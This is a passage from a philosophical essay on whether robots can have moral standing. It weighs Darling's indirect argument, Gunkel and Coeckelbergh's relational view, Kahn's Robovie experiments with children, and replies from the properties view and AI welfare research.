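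Darling is less sure in the book than in the article that one kind of cruelty leads to another. She reports that research on whether children who abuse animals become more violent is mixed, and she wants rules to rest on evidence about how robots change behaviour, not on intuition. But she doubts that research will ever fully settle the matter, and predicts that the law will follow people's emotions regardless, as it has with animals. Even someone who thinks such laws foolish could accept that prediction.

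Darling is more confident that empathy for robots is worth having. Some critics say it uses up concern people owe to one another. She replies that parents do not love their first child less when they have a second, and cites Park and Valentino (2019), who found that Americans with positive views of animal rights also tended to favour help for the poor. This shows that concern for animals and concern for the poor can go together, but not that either produces the other or that the same holds for concern for machines.

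### Gunkel's objections

Gunkel, in his 2018 work on robot rights, raises three objections to Darling's argument. One is that feelings vary, and it is unclear whose should count. In an example from Darling's own material, videos of people "torturing" Pleos appeared online, and some viewers found them funny while others accused the makers of horrible cruelty. A legislature could settle this by majority vote, as it does with horsemeat, but then a robot's protection would depend on its popularity. The objection is weaker against the claim that violence coarsens people, since a man who laughs while he smashes a Pleo may be the person it coarsens most.

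Gunkel also objects that the argument still derives duties from how robots appear. Darling could accept this, because on her view the appearance is what affects people. But a company would then bring its product closer to legal protection by adding a whimper, so the law would reward the manipulation by design that Turkle complains about.

His remaining objection is that Darling protects robots only as instruments of human interests. This seems harmless for a toy dinosaur, since there is nothing else to protect. But if a robot could suffer and looked like a filing cabinet, people would feel nothing when they hurt it, so Darling's argument would give it no protection, although the properties view would. Gunkel prefers to ground moral standing in relations rather than in human interests or inner properties.

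### Does cruelty to robots spread?

Darling takes the idea that cruelty coarsens people from Immanuel Kant, who held that people have no duties to animals themselves. Kant thought that a man who shoots his old dog does not wrong the dog but damages his own humanity, and that someone cruel to animals becomes hard with people too. Flattery, in *The Kant-Inspired Indirect Argument for Non-Sentient Robot Rights*, sets out the version for robots. If people regularly treat sentient-like robots badly, they become more likely to treat humans badly. Since they ought to avoid doing things that have this effect, they ought to avoid treating such robots badly.

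The argument depends almost entirely on the first of these statements, which Sweeney (2022) doubts in *Why Indirect Harms do not Support Social Robot Rights*. Darling had cited US reporting laws that treat animal abuse and child abuse as linked. Sweeney answers that a generally aggressive person may hurt both animals and children without one kind of abuse causing the other, a point Darling also makes in her book. Sweeney adds that the argument is harder to make for robots than for animals, because people believe that a dog yelps from pain but do not believe this of a robot. She thinks of a social robot as a mechanical object with a fictional character laid over it. She expects distress over a broken robot to fade as it does after a sad film, which people leave in tears and laugh about minutes later.

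Flattery replies that people's moral reactions often don't depend on their beliefs. In 2015 many people were upset by a video of a Boston Dynamics employee kicking Spot, the company's doglike robot, though nobody thought Spot could suffer. He argues that repeatedly suppressing such reactions may weaken them, and that people need them when dealing with one another. His examples show that people can react this way to something they know is a machine, but not that overriding the reaction weakens it. Surgeons learn to override a strong reaction to cutting people open, and this does not seem to make them violent.

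Kahn's results support Flattery here better than Flattery's own examples do. Sweeney assumes that people believe robots feel nothing, but even among the 15-year-olds who met Robovie, many thought it had feelings. Her objection is therefore weakest for children, whom Darling most wants to protect.

Most of the experiments so far don't test whether cruelty to robots leads to cruelty elsewhere. Darling and Palash Nandy, a master's student at MIT, asked over a hundred people to hit Hexbugs, small toys that scuttle like insects, with a mallet. Those who scored high on empathic concern hesitated longer or refused, especially when the Hexbug had a name. This suggests that empathy affects how people treat robots, but Darling's argument depends on whether treatment of robots changes people's empathy.

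Sweeney cites Hiniker and colleagues (2021), whose results suggest that children do not carry the ways of talking they practise with artificial agents into their general conversations with people. This is some comfort to parents who complain that voice assistants teach children to bark orders. But habits of speech are very different from cruelty, so we can learn little from this finding about whether a child who regularly kicks a robot dog will become rougher with other children.

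Research on violent video games offers an imperfect comparison. Flattery reports that a range of studies link the games to increased aggression while others find no link, and that none has conclusively tied them to real-world violence. He knew of no study showing that treating robots badly causes people to treat humans badly. A direct test would randomly assign some participants to mistreat lifelike robots for weeks, then compare how they and the other participants treat people. A single session of hitting a robot with a mallet would not be enough, since the claim is about what people do regularly.

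Darling admits that violence towards robots could instead be a healthy outlet, in which case a law against it would do harm. Flattery, who defends the Kantian argument against most of its critics, thinks that its supporters have a reason to make fewer of the robots they want to protect, because if mistreating lifelike robots is dangerous, one way to avoid the danger is not to build them.

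## Coeckelbergh and Gunkel on standing that arises in relationships

As an alternative to Darling's argument, Gunkel proposes the relational view, which holds that moral standing arises within relations and not from an entity's inner properties. Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher at the University of Vienna, shares this view. If they are right, Kahn's findings could matter much more than Turkle or Darling allows, because how a child treats Robovie would help determine whether it can be wronged.

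Neither philosopher uses Kahn this way. In *A Relational Approach to Moral Standing*, Gunkel and Coeckelbergh (2025) restate their view without citing him, and Gunkel's 2018 article doesn't cite him either. The 2025 omission is a little odd. The chapter calls for studies of how people "actually construct moral status" and names three from 2020 and 2021 as early successes, but Kahn's group had been publishing such studies since 2003.

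### Features as people experience them

Coeckelbergh proposed the view in a 2010 article on robot rights. He was arguing against what he later called the properties approach, which has three steps: some property, such as sentience, is enough for a certain moral status; an entity has that property; so it has that status. Coeckelbergh thinks philosophers cannot be sure of either premise, because they disagree about which property counts and can't look inside a robot, or even another person, to check for it.

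His alternative still relies on properties, but they are "properties-as-they-appear-to-us" within a social relation, not the robot's real features. For Robovie, the question would be how the robot appeared to a child who had just shaken its hand, hugged it and played a guessing game with it, rather than whether it was scared of the dark. Kahn's interviews come close to answering the first question.

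In *Growing Moral Relations* (2012), Coeckelbergh argued that the usual debate about moral status is misconceived, and examined what shapes how an entity appears to people. He applied this to robots in *The Moral Standing of Machines* (2013). He thinks that calling something "just a machine" is never neutral, because a culture's way of talking about machines already affects how people treat them. In the closet scene, he would count both the experimenter's "just a robot" and Robovie's protest at the remark as attempts to settle what Robovie is to the people in the room.

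### Whether robots can have rights and whether they should

Gunkel's 2018 article separates two questions that people often run together: whether robots can have rights and whether they should. This gives four combinations.

| Can they? | Should they? | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Robots are tools, and tools lack whatever it is that rights require. |
| Yes | Yes | A robot could come to have the right capacities, and would then deserve rights. |
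| Yes | No | People could give robots rights but would be unwise to do so (Bryson). |
| No | Yes | Robots feel nothing, but protecting them is good for people (Darling). |

Gunkel finds problems with all four and starts instead from Emmanuel Levinas, a French philosopher who put ethics before ontology. For Levinas, someone who comes face to face with another person has to respond before knowing what the other is, and turning away is also a response. Levinas meant only human others, but Gunkel asks whether animals and machines could also have a "face" in this sense.

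According to Gunkel and Coeckelbergh, people first decide whom to treat as mattering and then find in them the properties that justify the decision. This claim is partly psychological, and Kahn's results are consistent with it but do not establish it. Of the 37 children in the two groups with high moral scores for Robovie, 29 also tended to score high on seeing it as having a mind and as a companion. Gunkel could say that these children found a mind in Robovie because they already respected it, while a defender of the properties view would say they respected it because they thought it had a mind. The interview took place after the session, so the children's answers cannot show which came first.

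### From treating to having

Combined with Kahn's findings, the relational view suggests a short argument:

1. People treat some robots as moral others.
2. An entity has moral standing if people relate to it as having moral standing.
3. So some robots have moral standing.

Even the first premise is only partly true, because the children disagreed about Robovie, and the 15-year-olds granted it much less moral standing than the younger ones did. A psychologist can report this as a mixed result, but a relational theorist also has to say whose response counts. If each relationship confers its own standing, the same treatment might wrong Robovie in front of a nine-year-old but not in front of a teenager. The experimenter, who treated Robovie as equipment, also had a relationship with it.

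Anyone who bases moral standing on people's responses also needs to specify whether they mean what people do at the time or what they tell an interviewer afterwards. While an experimenter was putting Robovie away, 58% of the children looked at the first experimenter, but Kahn and colleagues recorded a verbal response to the scene from at most 4%. They separately counted remarks that children volunteered. Children seldom contradict an adult in a laboratory, so their silence is poor evidence that they did not care.

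The experiments that Gunkel's article does cite give weaker support than Kahn's. Astrid Rosenthal-von der Pütten's group showed people videos of someone tormenting or coddling a human, a small green robot or a green box. Bushwick's *Human Hearts Bleed for Abused Robots* reports that viewers had a definite emotional response to the robot's treatment. But people may also wince when someone smashes a violin, though they don't think the violin has been wronged. Kahn's three tests were designed to separate moral judgements from such reactions. For *Exploring the Abuse of Robots*, Bartneck and Hu imitated Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment by asking participants to give a robot electric shocks. They found that people had fewer concerns about abusing robots than about abusing other people.

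### Neither person nor thing

Perhaps the answers are so mixed because the children had no suitable category for Robovie. When asked whether Robovie is alive, 38% of them would not answer yes or no. Kahn and colleagues compare this question to asking whether an orange object is red or yellow. One might answer that it is both and neither, because red and yellow combine to make a distinct colour. The researchers describe such robots as "technologically alive", and call their idea of a new category of being "highly speculative".

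Gunkel makes a similar-sounding claim about a different distinction. In *Person, Thing, Robot* (2023), he criticises the division between persons and things on which Western moral and legal philosophy relies. Küster, Swiderska and Gunkel (2020), in *I saw it on YouTube!*, write that robots could transform the distinction between property and persons. Gunkel questions the existing categories, whereas Kahn proposes adding one. Something can be alive without being a person, as an oak is, so the 38% finding does not directly support Gunkel.

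The answers about ownership are more relevant to him, since many children who objected to putting Robovie in the closet still thought that people could own it. People view dogs similarly, buying and selling them while still thinking it possible to wrong one. This combination shows that the division between persons and things is too crude, but it doesn't require a new kind of being. A child's hesitation over whether Robovie is alive doesn't require one either, since someone can be unsure whether a virus is alive without thinking that viruses belong to a third category.

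### Can treatment confer standing?

Even if everyone treated Robovie as a moral other, it would not obviously follow that Robovie had moral standing, since how people treat a robot is a different matter from what they owe it. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh reply that the usual order is backwards, and that what an entity "is" derives from a prior "ought". But if the obligation comes first, a survey of people's behaviour can't establish it.

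In more recent work that offers a way to close the gap, Coeckelbergh argues that language helps create moral status, which then becomes a social fact within a community. A banknote is money because people treat it as money, not because of a hidden property in the paper. If the capacity to be wronged works the same way, a society that treats some people as things makes it true that nobody can wrong them.

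Gunkel and Coeckelbergh don't accept that. They present their view as a way to criticise such exclusions, which powerful groups have often justified by denying that others were rational or fully human. They answer critics who accuse them of relativism by saying they are pluralists. In their view, standards vary and people must work them out together, but a community's language and practices limit what its members can sensibly say about moral status. This answers the worry that any individual could make up a moral status on a whim, but it doesn't help someone whose whole community has decided that they don't count.

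Levinas could help here, since for him the other has a claim on people even when they ignore it. A cruel community could then be mistaken about whom it may mistreat, but so could the children who sided with Robovie, because people's responses would no longer confer standing. Kahn's results would show at most who noticed a claim. Kahn's findings seem to bear directly on the relational view's account of standing only if standing depends on how people actually respond, and in that case a cruel community can't be mistaken about whom it may mistreat.

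Another problem is that if relationships confer standing, the company designing a robot could create standing by scripting a plea like Robovie's, or avoid it by making the robot dull. Gunkel's objection to Darling, that her argument would abandon a suffering robot nobody felt for, also applies to this version of his own view. Coeckelbergh suggests that moral imagination can extend concern to entities with which people could have a relationship but don't. That would include the suffering robot, but people can imagine a relationship with almost anything, and it is hard to see how to choose among these possibilities without asking what the entities are like.

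Coeckelbergh has himself acknowledged the gap. In later work he grants that someone's caring about a teddy bear does not, at first sight, justify giving the bear moral standing. He adds that he personally does not see how robots could have any direct moral standing. He instead gives four conditions, any one of which would be enough for what he calls indirect moral standing:

- Other people would see someone who mistreated the robot as a bad person, or as likely to mistreat humans.
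- Somebody has become attached to the robot.
- The robot is a partner in play or work that is worth continuing.
- Users seriously doubt whether it has moral standing.

The first three conditions protect robots indirectly, because they concern people's character, feelings and projects. They cover more cases than Darling's argument, since a robot could qualify by comforting one patient, even if mistreating it would make nobody more callous. Robovie plausibly met the condition about play, because the experimenter cut short a game the child was enjoying.

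The condition about doubt is more ambitious. Coeckelbergh argues that because people have made terrible mistakes about who matters, giving a doubtful case some protection is wise. One user's doubt is enough at first, though others may challenge it. In *Why Care About Robots?* (2018), he similarly asks for "less certainty and more caution and patience" about moral standing. Kahn's results are more useful here than in the argument that treatment confers standing, because researchers can find out through interviews whether people are attached to a robot or unsure about it. But some doubts are easy to resolve. Any doubts a child had about Robovie presumably shrank when the researchers explained who had been operating it.

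### The reply from the properties view

Defenders of the properties view say that an appearance can be completely convincing and still be wrong. The standard illustration is John Searle's Chinese room, in which a man who knows no Chinese follows rules for answering Chinese questions with Chinese symbols. People outside the room think he understands the language, but he doesn't, and Searle concludes that a computer following a program need not understand anything either. Harris found that 43 of the publications he searched mention Searle, more than mention Kahn. Kahn and colleagues supply the evidence that children treat Robovie as a moral other, but they lean towards Searle's side and so are inclined to reject the conclusion that it is one.

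One can hold the properties view whether or not Searle is right about computers. Daniel Dennett, whom writers in this field often cite for the opposite view that artificial consciousness is possible, appears in 66 of the same publications. Someone who agrees with Dennett can still hold that a robot's moral standing depends on whether it is conscious, not on whether a child believes it is.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow goes further. He argued in 2002 that people must delude themselves about their relationship with a robot pet to benefit much from it, and that they have a weak duty to see the world accurately. If he is right, the attachment that Kahn's group found among AIBO owners is partly a moral failing and certainly gives AIBO no moral standing. This seems harsh on the owners, most of whom described AIBO as a piece of technology. But the relational view tends to leave out Sparrow's point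 that people can be at fault for relating to a thing in a way that doesn't fit it.

Henrik Skaug Sætra argues that the relational view is a properties view in camouflage, because how people relate to an entity depends on its properties. Kahn's comparison with a broom supports this argument, since the children presumably felt free to shut a broom away because it does not talk, play games or ask for hugs. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh answer that they meant only to change the role of properties, not to do without them. They argue that the properties view is itself the relational view in camouflage, because people have access only to how a thing appears, not to what it is in itself.

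They are right that people judge properties from appearances, but it does not follow that the appearances are what matter. People often correct one appearance with another. If a vet finds that a quiet dog has been in pain for weeks, the owner concludes that they were wrong about the dog, not that their relationship with it has changed. Similarly, a child who learns about Robovie's operators has discovered a mistake. Sven Nyholm takes a middle position. He thinks Gunkel is probably right that people do not usually establish an entity's properties before working out how to treat it, but he holds that mental properties still help determine which treatment is appropriate. His position accounts for both the children's quick sympathy and the possibility that it was misplaced.

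Gabriel Lima and colleagues tested whether interacting with an AI system changes the moral standing people ascribe to it. Their study appeared in *Should Robots Have Standing?*, a collection that Coeckelbergh helped edit, and is one of those that he and Gunkel cite as successes. In online experiments, participants judged an AI system's moral standing either before or after seeing images it had made. Seeing the images made no significant difference to their judgments. Lima and colleagues suggest that relational and property-based ideas may be intertwined in people's minds. The experiment is a weak test of the relational view, though, because looking at pictures is a much more limited relationship than the children had with Robovie.

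### AI welfare research

Research on AI welfare, which asks whether AI systems have interests of their own that people should protect, has mostly followed the properties view. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh's example is Jeff Sebo's *The Moral Circle* (2025), which bases the case for moral status on the capacity for sentience, or even a high probability of it. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), a report by Robert Long, Sebo and others, urges AI companies to assess their systems for signs of consciousness and robust agency.

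For this kind of research, what the public thinks about a machine could count as evidence only if people were good at detecting the relevant properties. The experiments with Robovie and with Freier's character give little reason to think children are good at this, because most did not detect the hidden operators and a scripted objection swayed many of them.

Sebo and Coeckelbergh agree that people should sometimes protect an entity without being sure that it has moral standing. For Sebo, this depends on the probability that the machine has standing, which should fall if researchers learn that someone in the next room is controlling it, no matter how many children still feel sorry for it. Coeckelbergh's condition instead concerns the doubts of the people who deal with the machine. Kahn's interviews can measure those doubts but not Sebo's probability.
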